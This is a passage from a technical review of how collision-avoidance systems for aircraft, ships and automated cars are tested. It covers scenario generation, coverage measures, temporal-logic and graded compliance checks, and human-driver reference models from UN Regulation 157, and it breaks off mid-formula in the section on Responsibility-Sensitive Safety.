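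Most encounter models use one network for the starting state and a second, called a dynamic Bayesian network, for the changes from one time step to the next. The simulator applies the second network at each step, so an aircraft might start a turn at one step and end a climb a few steps later. The result is two complete flight paths, which together make one test case. The avoidance system can then change the ownship's path.

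If air traffic control is in contact with both aircraft, its instructions link their movements, so a correlated model samples the two paths jointly. For aircraft flying by sight without such instructions, an uncorrelated model samples each path separately and then combines them. Both kinds of model need data, but there may be too few recorded flights for new types of aircraft, such as air taxis. Engineers then base part of the model on expert judgment.

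### Crash types, PEGASUS and the ISO standards for cars

Car testers often begin with a pre-crash typology, a classification of the situations that lead to crashes. One comes from the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), a US study that recorded drivers in instrumented cars. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this typology as 13 categories containing about 95 kinds of conflict. It includes 17 kinds of rear-end conflict and 4 kinds of head-on conflict, but these counts do not measure how often each kind happens.

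The German PEGASUS project developed a method for turning the names in a typology into tests of highway automation. It describes a driving situation in six layers: the road, fixed infrastructure such as signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving road users, weather and light, and digital information. Engineers use the layers to define logical scenarios, give each parameter a range, and test in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026), the project was started because proving safety by distance driven is impractical.

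International standards have since adopted this approach. ISO 34502 (2022) sets out a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation and groups critical scenarios by whether the problem arises in perception, surrounding traffic or vehicle control. Three familiar traffic scenarios are the cut-in, the cut-out and the braking leader. In the examples below, the automated car travels at 100 km/h and reacts instantly. The last column gives the minimum constant deceleration needed to avoid contact.

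| Scenario | What happens | One concrete case | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | A car moves into the lane just ahead | It travels at 70 km/h and enters 20 m ahead | 1.7 m/s² |
| Cut-out | The car ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle | A stationary car is 80 m ahead | 4.8 m/s² |
| Braking leader | The car ahead brakes | It is 40 m ahead at 100 km/h and stops at 6 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |

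Each row is one point in a logical scenario, which sets a range for each parameter. Reducing the cut-in gap from 20 to 10 meters doubles the braking needed, so the chosen ranges largely determine how hard the test is.

For the next step, ISO 34505 (2025) defines how to rate scenarios and gives a general method for deriving test cases from the rated scenarios. The Chinese outlet 天天值得买 (2026) reports in *我国牵头制定！这一自动驾驶新国际标准正式发布* that the ratings cover exposure (how often a scenario occurs), complexity and criticality (how dangerous it is). Chinese and German experts led the work on the standard, which began in 2022.

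### From ranges to concrete cases

A logical scenario can't run until every parameter has a value. The most direct way to assign values is a grid, which divides each parameter's range into steps and includes every combination. The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu has five continuous encounter variables: distance, bearing, relative heading and the two speeds. Ten values for each give 100,000 cases. Adding nine values of τ, the time until vertical separation is lost, and five previous advisories raises the total to 4.5 million.

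Even that grid is coarse. Ten bearings spread around a full circle are 36 degrees apart, so at a range of 20,000 feet, neighboring intruder positions are more than 12,000 feet apart. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet. Using twenty values instead of ten for each variable would halve the spacing but multiply the number of cases by 32.

Most of those cases would also be useless. An intruder 20,000 feet away on a straight path will pass within 500 feet only if its motion relative to the ownship points within 1.4 degrees of the ownship. If every direction of relative motion were equally likely, fewer than one case in a hundred would be an encounter.

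DNV's scenario generator avoids this waste by working backward from the meeting. The user chooses the encounter type, the ownship's speed and course, and a time range for the meeting, typically 10 to 20 minutes. The program picks a time from that range and calculates where the ownship will be at that time. It places the intruder at or near that point and works out where the intruder must have started.

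For example, suppose the ownship travels north at 10 knots and should meet a 12-knot ship after 15 minutes. By then, the ownship has covered a = 2.5 nautical miles and the intruder b = 3. If the intruder starts at a bearing θ of 45 degrees to the right, its initial distance s follows from the law of cosines:

s² − 2as cos θ + a² = b²

The positive solution is s = 4.19 miles, and the intruder must steer about 261 degrees, slightly south of west. The program then checks that the result is the encounter type the user requested and that the intruder's path does not cross land. If either check fails, it draws new values. The user can also let the intruder pass anywhere within a chosen radius of the ownship's future position. With several intruders, each can have its own meeting time and miss distance, so they need not all meet the ownship at the same time, as they artificially do in the Imazu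 problem.

### Choosing among too many cases

Boundary-value selection tests the ends of each range, where software often fails. A common version starts with every variable at a typical value, then moves one at a time to its minimum, just above its minimum, just below its maximum, and its maximum. With five variables, this takes only 21 cases, including the one in which every variable is typical. Testers can add cases on both sides of a legal limit, such as 112 and 113 degrees around the overtaking boundary.

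This works well for written rules because engineers know where the thresholds are. A learned controller switches from one advisory to another at its own boundaries, which need not match the legal thresholds. Changing one variable at a time also misses failures that depend on two unusual values at once.

Pairwise testing, a form of combinatorial selection, includes every pair of values for every two variables at least once. For five variables with ten values each, it needs at least 100 cases and usually somewhat more, compared with 100,000 for the full grid. It can miss any failure that requires a particular combination of three values. In encounters, all five variables together determine whether two aircraft meet, so a pairwise selection from the raw variables would mostly produce aircraft that miss each other. Pairwise selection is more useful for combining conditions such as visibility,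 sea state and type of intruder once a generator has guaranteed the encounter.

Grouping similar scenarios can reduce a set further. Lee and his co-authors gave each scenario a code of zeros and ones for the encounter type, the sector the other ship was in, the applicable rule, the required action and the number of ships. They then grouped scenarios whose codes differed in only a few positions. Of the 29 open-sea scenarios, six share one code, for simple crossings with a duty to give way, and six share another, for simple crossings with a duty to stand on.

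Scenarios with the same code can differ. Two collisions have the same give-way code, but one happened in daylight with half-meter waves and the other at night with 2- to 3-meter waves and visibility of one nautical mile. In the second, the ships were probably out of each other's sight when the risk began, so the rule for restricted visibility would have applied instead of the crossing rule. Keeping only one scenario from the group could remove the case with the different expected maneuver.

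Testers can also rank scenarios by exposure or severity. Ranking by exposure favors the situations the system will meet most often but drops the rare ones. Pedersen and colleagues expect a long tail of traffic situations, with some appearing only after 10, 100 or even 1,000 years of operation. Ranking by severity keeps the dangerous encounters, but the share of failed tests no longer reflects how often the system would fail in service.

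Importance sampling combines the two. The simulator draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic, and the tester corrects for this by multiplying each result by p/q, where p is the encounter's real-traffic probability and q is its probability in the test. If a type of encounter is 100 times as common in the test, each result counts for one hundredth. The method requires a model that supplies p, so it works with aircraft encounter models but not with a bare list such as Imazu's. Katz and colleagues add that choosing a good q can be difficult.

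### Measuring coverage

Scenario coverage is the share of a defined set of scenarios, or of a parameter space, that the tests have exercised. The result depends heavily on what the tester counts. Suppose a ship tester distinguishes three encounter types, two speeds and two levels of visibility, which makes 12 combinations, and runs five tests:

- head-on, slow, clear
- head-on, fast, fog
- crossing, slow, fog
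- crossing, fast, clear
- overtaking, slow, clear

Suppose also that 60 percent of encounters are crossings, 30 percent overtakings and 10 percent head-on, that half are fast, that 10 percent happen in fog, and that these factors are independent. The same five tests then have four different coverage figures:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Category coverage | Encounter types tested | 3 of 3 = 100% |
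| Pairwise coverage | Pairs of values tested together | 14 of 16 = 87.5% |
| Cell coverage | Full combinations tested | 5 of 12 = 42% |
| Exposure-weighted coverage | Probability of the tested combinations in real traffic | 48.5% |

The choice of coverage measure also affects which test the tester adds next. A slow crossing in clear weather would raise exposure-weighted coverage by 27 points without changing pairwise coverage. A fast overtaking in fog would bring pairwise coverage to 100 percent but raise exposure-weighted coverage by only 1.5 points. Coverage counts the tests that ran, whatever their results, so neither figure is the probability that the controller is safe.

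ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when a car's components work as designed, requires sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that this space includes both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The percentage of listed scenarios tested can measure coverage of only the known ones. For the unknown ones, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and long-term testing with fleets of vehicles.

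Even known scenarios have to be identified in recorded data. Yildiz and colleagues had people label driving scenes, typically about ten seconds long, with the SHRP2 conflict categories. They used these labels to tune a large vision-language model, which then labeled many more scenes. Finally, they trained a small model that needs little compute to reproduce the labels from data that the car's perception system already produces. Mistakes in the large model's labels can carry over into the coverage figure.

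Other recent measures use different units. PhysCov uses a car's sensor readings and possible movements to estimate the region around the car that could affect it. Graph-based measures describe how traffic is arranged. Mühlenstädt and Bause turn each scene into a graph with a node for every road user and edges for four relations: leading, following, driving in a neighboring lane and driving in the opposite direction. They define 18 archetypes, which are small graphs for patterns such as a cut-in, a cut-out or a row of cars, and a program searches every scene for them.

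The two researchers compared 17,000 recorded scenes from six US cities with 2,050 scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The archetypes covered 62 percent of the nodes, which represent road users. A cut-out at an intersection appeared in 8.2 percent of the real scenes but only 0.3 percent of the simulated ones, while simple following was more common in simulation, at 42.3 percent against 31.8 percent. Speeds could also differ within the same pattern. When a car had both a leader and a neighbor, the simulated neighbors rarely drove at 12 to 15 meters per second, a common range in the recordings.

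These counts still depend on a hand-written list of archetypes, so Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to convert each graph into a list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar numbers. A tester can then look for real scenes that have no simulated scene with similar numbers, even if nobody has named the pattern. Mühlenstädt and Bause mostly analyze single moments, but a cut-in unfolds over several seconds. They describe an extension that links successive moments, which could distinguish a car that has just entered the lane from one that has been there all along.

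## Writing the expected maneuver as a checkable condition

A program can score thousands of runs only if the tester has written the expected maneuver as a condition the program can check. An input-output property restricts a single output of the controller, while a temporal-logic formula covers the whole trajectory. A graded score gives partial credit for following the rules, and an outcome measure records how close the craft came to each other. The same run can pass some of these checks and fail others.

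### A box of inputs and a forbidden output

An input-output property consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every one of them. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues define ten such properties for the ACAS Xu networks. Property 3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead and closing:

| Input | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder, ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
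| Bearing, θ | −0.06 to 0.06 radians, or 3.4° either side of the nose |
| Relative heading, ψ | At least 3.10 radians, so 177.6° to 180° |
| Ownship speed | At least 980 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | At least 960 ft/s |

For every input x in this box, the score of "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five. Since the lowest score wins in these networks, this means

y_clear(x) > min y_a(x)

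where the minimum is over the four turn advisories a. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The three exceptions are those for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and 60 seconds or more until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

The condition is easy to compute, but the box covers only about one part in 40 million of the volume that the five ranges span. The head-on test described earlier, which began at 20,000 feet, is far outside it. The box also excludes its mirror image, in which the intruder's heading is a degree or two to the other side of exactly opposite, because the paper measures angles from −π to π and the property includes only the positive end.

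The box also comes too late in the encounter to test avoidance. The aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet in that time, and every pair in the box will pass within 500 feet horizontally whatever the network outputs. Property 3 is therefore only a sanity check that the network does not output "clear of conflict", which would be absurd for an intruder at that range.

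Any of the four turns satisfies the property, including a left turn that breaks the right-of-way rule. Property 5 does specify a direction. It requires "strong right" when an intruder on a nearly opposite heading is 250 to 400 feet away and 11 to 23 degrees to the left, but it applies to only one network. Property 4 is the overtaking version of property 3, with a slower intruder ahead on the same heading. None of the ten properties is specific to crossing encounters. Seven of them fix the two headings as nearly opposite or nearly the same, and the other three allow any heading.

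More properties could fill these gaps, but every input-output property is an open-loop check, so it can't require the ownship to hold its turn, turn within 30 seconds or miss the intruder by a given distance.

### Temporal logic and the ship rules

Temporal logic adds time to ordinary logical statements. A formula starts from simple conditions on the state of both craft at one moment, such as "the distance is at least 500 feet", and combines them with operators:

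| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment from a to b ("always") |
| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment from a to b ("eventually") |
| φ U ψ | φ holds until ψ becomes true ("until") |
| φ ⇒ ψ | If φ holds, ψ must hold too |

Without an interval, G and F refer to the whole remaining run.

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, write the COLREGs for two motor ships in this form. With their values for a 175-meter container ship filled in, the rule for a give-way ship in a crossing is

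G( persistent crossing ⇒ F[0, 130 s] (right turn of at least 20°) ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] (no longer on a collision course) )

A crossing is persistent if it begins now and would last at least 60 seconds if both ships held course and speed. The 60 seconds represent the time a human operator would need to decide that the encounter is real. The ship then has another 70 seconds to make the turn. The head-on and overtaking rules have the same structure.

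The stand-on rule uses "until":

G( stand-on ⇒ (no turning U no longer stand-on) )

The tolerance for "no turning" is 10 degrees. The give-way rules override the stand-on rule, and a separate emergency rule overrides all the others. The emergency rule covers cases where a give-way ship fails to act. An emergency begins when the other ship, within limits on its speed and acceleration, could reach the ownship's path at the same time as the ownship within the next 180 seconds.

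These formulas are much closer to the law than a box of inputs. They include the order of events and state their thresholds explicitly, so a reviewer who thinks that 20 degrees is too small a turn can change it. The COLREGs don't define what minimizing the risk of collision means in the last moments, and Krasowski and Althoff conclude that they can't specify it formally. Instead, they use an algorithm to choose the expected emergency maneuver from three options: steering behind the other ship, turning 90 degrees, or accelerating away.

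A ship can also satisfy the crossing formula while maneuvering in ways the rules discourage, because the formula requires only that the collision course end at some moment within the window. A ship that turned back would start a new encounter, with another 130 seconds to turn. The tester would need a further condition to enforce Rule 8, which discourages a succession of small alterations.

Krasowski and Althoff use the formulas to restrict a learned controller to actions that satisfy them. In their simulations, this controller always complied and never collided, while controllers without the restriction often broke the rules and collided. That is good evidence that the restriction works, but not that the formulas express the law correctly, because the controller and the test use the same formulas. The formulas also cover only encounters between two ships, since a third ship can make the duties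 contradictory.

### How much a run passes by

A true-or-false verdict treats a near failure like an easy pass. In signal temporal logic, a variant for continuous measurements, a formula also yields a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Each simple condition gets a margin, and the program combines the margins as follows:

- "and" takes the smaller margin, and "or" the larger
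- "not" reverses the sign
- "always" takes the smallest margin over the interval, and "eventually" the largest

Suppose a specification for a head-on encounter between two aircraft at the same altitude requires a right turn of at least 30 degrees within 30 seconds and a miss distance of at least 500 feet:

F[0, 30 s] (right turn ≥ 30°) ∧ G (distance ≥ 500 ft)

To make degrees and feet comparable, the tester divides each margin by its threshold. A 42-degree right turn that misses by 900 feet gives

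- turn: (42 − 30) / 30 = 0.4
- distance: (900 − 500) / 500 = 0.8

The robustness is the smaller of the two margins, 0.4, so the run passes. A 42-degree left turn against an intruder that flies straight also misses by 900 feet. It counts as a right turn of −42 degrees, which gives a turn margin of −2.4, so the robustness is −2.4 and the run fails.

In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) interpret the number geometrically. They consider the widest tube around a trajectory in which every trajectory still satisfies the formula. Its width measures how large a disturbance the run can tolerate, and the calculation with minimums and maximums is an easier way to approximate it. Because an average over many runs can hide a few bad ones, they focus on the worst part of the distribution. They compare four neural lane-keeping controllers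 in a driving simulator on that basis and choose the least risky.

Robustness is the smallest margin, so the other margins do not affect it. The strong right turn described earlier lasted twelve seconds, covered 36 degrees, and missed the intruder by about 4,300 feet. Its margins are 0.2 and 7.6, so its robustness is 0.2, half that of the run that missed by 900 feet.

Units can distort the result too. In raw units, the margins of the 42-degree right turn would be 0.21 radians and 400 feet. The minimum would be the angle, even if the aircraft cleared the 500-foot limit by only one foot. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, avoid this by converting every margin into seconds. They divide distances by the ship's top speed, angles by its fastest turn rate and speeds by its greatest acceleration. A ship that should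 turn 20 degrees but never turns then has a margin of about −23 seconds. Their results show a cluster of runs near −20 seconds, in which the ship attempted no maneuver.

The same study shows a more serious problem with rules of the form "if there is an encounter, then maneuver". A run with no encounter satisfies such a rule vacuously. Müller and his co-authors tested a learned ship controller in 10,000 random scenarios. It complied in 95.7 percent of them, but the give-way rules applied in only 21 percent. Where they applied, compliance was 78.3 percent. In a harder set of scenarios, built to provoke violations, compliance was 57.6 percent overall and 35.9 percent where a rule applied.

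A compliance rate is hard to interpret without the share of runs in which the rule applied. The controller influences that share, because its course partly determines whether a persistent encounter develops. Müller and colleagues compute separate robustness values for the "if" and "then" parts of the rule, so a tester can tell whether a ship obeyed the rule or the rule never applied.

### Partial credit for following the rules

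Robustness measures the distance from a fixed boundary, while a graded score reflects someone's judgment of how bad each departure is. In *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) object that many researchers claim COLREG compliance without defining it. They give each encounter two scores from 0 to 100 percent, one for safety and one for compliance, and base the scoring settings on court rulings and experience at sea.

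The safety score starts from the distance at closest approach. The evaluator chooses four distances, for a collision, a near miss, the minimum acceptable pass and the preferred pass, and assigns a score to each. If a near miss at 100 meters scores 30 percent and the minimum acceptable pass at 200 meters scores 60 percent, a pass at 150 meters scores 45 percent.

The score can also take account of where the ships are pointing, since crossing close ahead of another ship is more dangerous than passing the same distance behind it. If β is the ownship's bearing as seen from the other ship, measured from that ship's bow, the factor is

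(1 − cos β) / (1 − cos 80°)

up to 80 degrees, and 1 beyond that. A ship that is 40 degrees off the other's bow at closest approach gets 28 percent.

How the evaluator combines the two parts can decide the result. With 90 percent for distance and 28 percent for direction, an equal average gives 59 percent, but multiplying gives 25 percent. Woerner and his co-authors offer both methods and several others, and leave the choice to the evaluator.

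The compliance score begins at 100 percent and loses points for specific faults. Some of the default deductions are:

| Fault | Deduction |
|---|---|
| A ship in a head-on encounter turns too little | 50% for no turn, falling steadily to zero at 30° |
| A stand-on ship changes course | Zero up to 2°, rising steadily to 50% at 30° |
| A ship that must maneuver acts late | A chosen maximum, multiplied by the share of the detection distance that the ship has used up |

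For a head-on encounter, the score also includes a factor for the passing side:

((sin θ − 1) / 2)² · ((sin β − 1) / 2)²

where θ is the other ship's bearing from the ownship. If the ships pass left side to left side, both angles are 270 degrees and the factor is 1. If they pass right side to right side, it is zero. If one of them turned so late that the other is only 30 degrees to the left of its bow, it is 0.56.

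Graded scores suit vague laws because they don't force a single boundary on terms such as "substantial action". A stand-on ship that drifts 8 degrees off course passes Krasowski and Althoff's formula but loses about 11 percent under the graded score. The graded score fits better because few mariners would call that drift either perfect or a violation.

But the scores depend on settings that are easy to overlook. For example, if a ship that must maneuver turns right by only 15 degrees, the default settings deduct 25 percent in a head-on encounter but nothing in a crossing. This is because the procedure for give-way ships ignores deductions of this kind below 30 percent, which in practice exempts any turn of more than 12 degrees. Under Krasowski and Althoff's formulas, the same turn fails in both encounters. According to Woerner and colleagues, common practice expects at least 30 degrees, and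 case law sets a minimum of 35.

The method also has no pass mark, which its inventors leave to the certifying agency. A score of 80 percent has no fixed meaning until the agency has set the distances, weights and threshold. A high score for timing can also offset a low score for how the ship passes the other vessel, unless the evaluator sets a separate minimum for each part. A few rules are still absolute. For example, a ship that turns left or holds course in a head-on encounter fails to comply with Rule 14.

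*Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) says automatic scoring is necessary because ship testing requires a large number of simulations. Trials on the water can also be large. *Multi-contact protocol-constrained collision avoidance for autonomous marine vehicles* describes ten complex scenarios with up to five interacting boats, which produced more than 6,150 encounters between pairs. The study evaluates safety, compliance, distance efficiency, and time efficiency separately, so a rule violation is still visible when the route is short.

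### Counting near misses

Aircraft testers rely mainly on outcomes, and the basic one is the near mid-air collision (NMAC). In their aircraft review, Katz and colleagues explain that testers count NMACs instead of collisions because a simulator can detect an NMAC by treating both aircraft as points, but would need their exact shapes to detect a collision. Fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision. The NMAC limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically reflect the typical size of crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller limits for small drones.

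An NMAC count alone depends on how dangerous the encounters were to begin with. The risk ratio corrects for this:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without it)

The tester runs the same encounters with and without the avoidance system, then divides the number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) with the system by the number without it. A ratio of 1 means that the system makes no overall difference, and a ratio above 1 means that it adds risk. Suppose 100 of 10,000 encounters end in an NMAC without the system. If the system prevents 90 of these but its maneuvers turn 5 safe passes into NMACs, 15 occur with the system and the ratio is 0.15.

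The estimates for TCAS given earlier convert directly:

| Equipment | Reduction in collision risk | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft has TCAS | About 8 times | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Both have TCAS and follow its advisories | About 62 times | 1/62 ≈ 0.016 |

Of 1,000 encounters that would have ended in an NMAC, this leaves the equivalent of about 125 in the first case and 16 in the second. The estimates are for collisions and the ratio is for NMACs, so the conversion assumes that TCAS doesn't change the probability that an NMAC is a collision.

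A risk ratio is meaningful only if the encounters are drawn in realistic proportions, and those in a fixed list such as the Imazu problem are not. The ratio also doesn't show how the system achieved its result. A system that ordered a turn whenever it detected another aircraft might have an excellent ratio, but pilots would soon stop trusting it. Aircraft testers therefore also count reversals, alerts in harmless encounters, and advisories that make one aircraft pass through the other's altitude.

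"Well clear" is a stricter outcome than avoiding an NMAC, and it applies before any collision avoidance system needs to act. In less structured airspace, pilots have to remain well clear of each other by sight. The right-of-way rules give no distance for it, so testers have to choose one, and ship studies show how much their choices can differ. Müller and colleagues draw a 900-meter-radius circle around each ship and don't allow the circles to touch, so the ships must stay 1,800 meters apart. The zone in the tanker study extends at most 960 meters, so a pass at 1,200 meters is acceptable there but counts as a failure for Müller and colleagues.

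### Conduct or outcome

The left turn in the head-on example missed by 900 feet and failed. Someone who cares only about collisions could reasonably ask why. The answer depends on the intruder. Suppose the two aircraft fly at equal speeds, and the intruder may also turn by 42 degrees at the same moment as the ownship. If both turn instantly, the results are:

| Ownship turns | Intruder | Miss distance | Ownship's conduct | Outcome |
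|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Flies straight | 900 ft | Pass | Pass |
| Right | Turns right, as the rule requires | About 1,700 ft | Pass | Pass |
| Right | Turns left | Collision | Pass | Fail |
| Left | Flies straight | 900 ft | Fail | Pass |
| Left | Turns right, as the rule requires | Collision | Fail | Fail |
| Left | Turns left | About 1,700 ft | Fail | Pass |

In the fifth row, the left turn causes a collision with an intruder that obeys the law. A conduct test finds this fault in one run, whatever the intruder does, but an outcome test finds it only if the scenario set includes an intruder that turns right. Many simulated intruders hold their course.

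Conduct tests have the opposite weakness. In the third row, the ownship does what the rule requires and collides anyway because the intruder breaks the rule. A controller that noticed the intruder's left turn and reversed its own might avoid the collision but fail a strict conduct test. The law is less strict than that. Under both the air rules and the COLREGs, a craft is expected to depart from the normal maneuver when that is how to avoid a collision. Woerner and his co-authors note that courts have repeatedly found stand-on ships partly at fault, usually 25 percent, for failing to maneuver before a collision.

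Formal specifications can account for the intruder's behavior in two ways. Müller and colleagues force the simulated intruder to obey the rules that apply to it, so any violation is the learned controller's fault. This makes the verdict fair but leaves out the third row, where the intruder fails to act. Krasowski and Althoff's emergency rule covers that case and suspends the ordinary duties. But the law prescribes no particular maneuver at that stage, so a tester can check little beyond whether the ships stayed apart.

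In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, the crew of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory, which the other aircraft's system assumed they would follow. Katz and colleagues count the TCAS logic as a factor because it performs poorly when behavior differs greatly from its assumptions. The risk ratio of 0.016 applies only when both crews respond, so it doesn't describe an encounter like this one.

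The case for judging outcomes is stronger when more than two craft meet. In *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation*, Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov argue that strict compliance loses its value in these encounters because the rules can conflict, which makes any verdict very subjective. They propose measures of "good seamanship" that still apply. Their objection to using compliance as the only test is sound, but it doesn't apply to the ordinary two-ship encounter, where the duties are usually clear and the other crew relies on them.

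Testers should therefore judge both separately. The combined formula for the head-on example shows why. In the third row, the distance margin is (0 − 500) / 500 = −1, so the collision has a robustness of −1. The harmless left turn in the fourth row has a robustness of −2.4. A tester who ranked failures by robustness would rank a wrong turn that missed by 900 feet as worse than a collision. Changing the scale could reverse the order, but the tester would have to decide how many degrees of wrong turn are as bad as a crash. If the tester instead records the ownship's conduct, the miss distance and whether the intruder obeyed the rules, the third row is clearly a collision that the required turn did not prevent, and the fourth is a violation that did no harm.

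## Human-driver models as the standard for automated cars

Pilots and ships' officers rely on each other to turn in a known direction, so their rules specify the turn. A driver who is cut off on a highway has no such convention to follow, and the right response may be to brake, swerve or do both, depending on the gap and on who is in the next lane. Road tests therefore seldom prescribe one maneuver. Testers check whether the automated car avoided the crash and, if it did not, whether a competent human driver would have.

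Some crashes are physically unavoidable, so a test that allowed no collisions would eventually fail every car. But if the test excused every collision started by someone else, it would pass a car that never braked. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes two alternatives from the ISO 34502 framework. The tester can set a maximum rate of hazardous behavior, or simulate a reference driver in each scenario and require the car to do at least as well.

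### The simulated driver in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which predates the UN's broader 2026 regulation on automated driving, takes the second approach. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or oncoming traffic. An active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Annex 3 defines "preventable" by simulating how a competent and careful driver would respond when another vehicle cuts in, or when the vehicle ahead cuts out or brakes, and the system should avoid any crash that the simulated driver avoids.

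The annex offers two driver models. The simpler one, called the careful-driver model here, can only brake. In a cut-in it works as follows:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 meters from the center of its lane. When its center passes that limit, the driver starts to perceive a cut-in.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car begins to slow.
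4. The driver brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
5. The deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

In a cut-out, the danger limit is instead a headway of 2 seconds. When the vehicle ahead brakes, perception starts once its deceleration exceeds 5 m/s². Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) note in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that the regulation gives no source or reason for these values.

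### One cut-in, worked through

Suppose an automated car travels at 100 km/h and a car in the next lane at 70 km/h. When the other car is 19 meters ahead, it starts to move across at 1 meter per second. Both cars are 1.8 meters wide and 4.5 meters long, and both start in the middle of lanes 3.5 meters wide. The closing speed is 8.33 m/s. (The regulation's charts of results stop at 60 km/h, but the formulas work at any speed.)

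The other car passes the wandering limit after 0.375 seconds, so the simulated driver begins to brake after 0.375 + 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.525 seconds. By then the gap is

19 − 8.33 × 1.525 = 6.3 m

and the time to collision is 0.76 seconds, well under the limit of 2. While the deceleration builds up, the gap shrinks by another 4.5 meters and the closing speed falls to 6.06 m/s. Removing the rest takes 6.06² / (2 × 7.6) = 2.4 meters. The driver therefore needs about 7.0 meters and has 6.3, and hits the other car at a relative speed of about 11 km/h.

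Under this model, the crash is unpreventable. If the other car had started crossing 20 meters ahead instead of 19, the simulated driver would have avoided it with 0.3 meters to spare.

The regulation also contains a direct rule for cut-ins, and here it gives the opposite answer. The system must avoid the collision if

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed and the tester measures the time to collision when the other car's front tire is 0.3 meters past the lane marking. The rule applies if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In this case the tire reaches that point after 1.15 seconds. The time to collision is then 1.13 seconds and the limit is 1.04, so the system must avoid the crash. The rule is a requirement, whereas the driver models are only guidance, so a car that crashed here would fail.

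### The fuzzy safety model

The annex's other model represents a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. In a cut-in, it doesn't wait for the other car to leave a wandering zone. It checks whether the other car is ahead, slower and moving sideways toward the automated car, and whether it would arrive before the automated car had gone past:

d_lat / v_lat < (d + L₁ + L₂) / (v_e − v_c) + 0.1 s

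Here d_lat is the sideways gap, v_lat the sideways speed, d the gap ahead, L₁ and L₂ the lengths of the cars, and v_e and v_c the speeds of the automated car and the one cutting in. In the example, the left side is 1.7 seconds and the right side is 3.5 seconds, so the check detects a risk as soon as the other car starts to cut in.

The model then computes two numbers between 0 and 1. The proactive metric (PFS) measures whether the gap would be enough if the other car braked hard. It uses a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s², hard braking of 6 m/s², braking of 7 m/s² by the other car, and a standstill distance of 2 meters:

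d_safe = 0.75 v_e + v_e² / (2 × 4) − v_c² / (2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75 v_e + v_e² / (2 × 6) − v_c² / (2 × 7)

The model subtracts another 2 meters from the actual gap before comparing it with these distances. PFS is 1 below d_unsafe, falls linearly between d_unsafe and d_safe, and is 0 above d_safe. In the example, d_safe is 92 meters and d_unsafe is 58 meters, so PFS is 1 at 19 meters.

The critical metric (CFS) assumes instead that the other car holds its speed. For a car that is not yet braking, its two distances are

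d_safe = 0.75 (v_e − v_c) + (v_e − v_c)² / (2 × 4)

d_unsafe = 0.75 (v_e − v_c) + (v_e − v_c)² / (2 × 6)

or 14.9 and 12.0 meters here. CFS is therefore 0 at first and rises as the gap closes. The driver's deceleration is 4 × PFS while CFS is 0, and 4 + 2 × CFS after that. It starts 0.75 seconds after the model detects the risk and builds up at 12.65 m/s³. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still uses the same values.

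In the example, braking begins after 0.75 seconds, when the cars are 12.8 meters apart. Comfortable braking alone would leave 2.8 meters between them. The model brakes harder than that because CFS is already above 0, so the crash counts as preventable under this model.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. It doesn't imitate a driver. It defines safe distances and a duty to respond when another road user makes them too short. The minimum distance to a car ahead is

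d_min = v_e ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_e + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_c² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the response time, a is the greatest acceleration during that time, b_min is the braking that the rear car must at least achieve, and b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car. RSS leaves the values to its user. With a = 0 and the fuzzy model's other values, d_min is the same as d_unsafe in the proactive metric, 58 meters.

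A gap of 19 meters is far below that, but RSS treats the situation as dangerous only when the sideways gap is too small as well. If the automated car stays in the middle of its lane and neither car accelerates sideways during the response time, the sideways minimum is

v_lat ρ + v_lat² / (2 b_lat)

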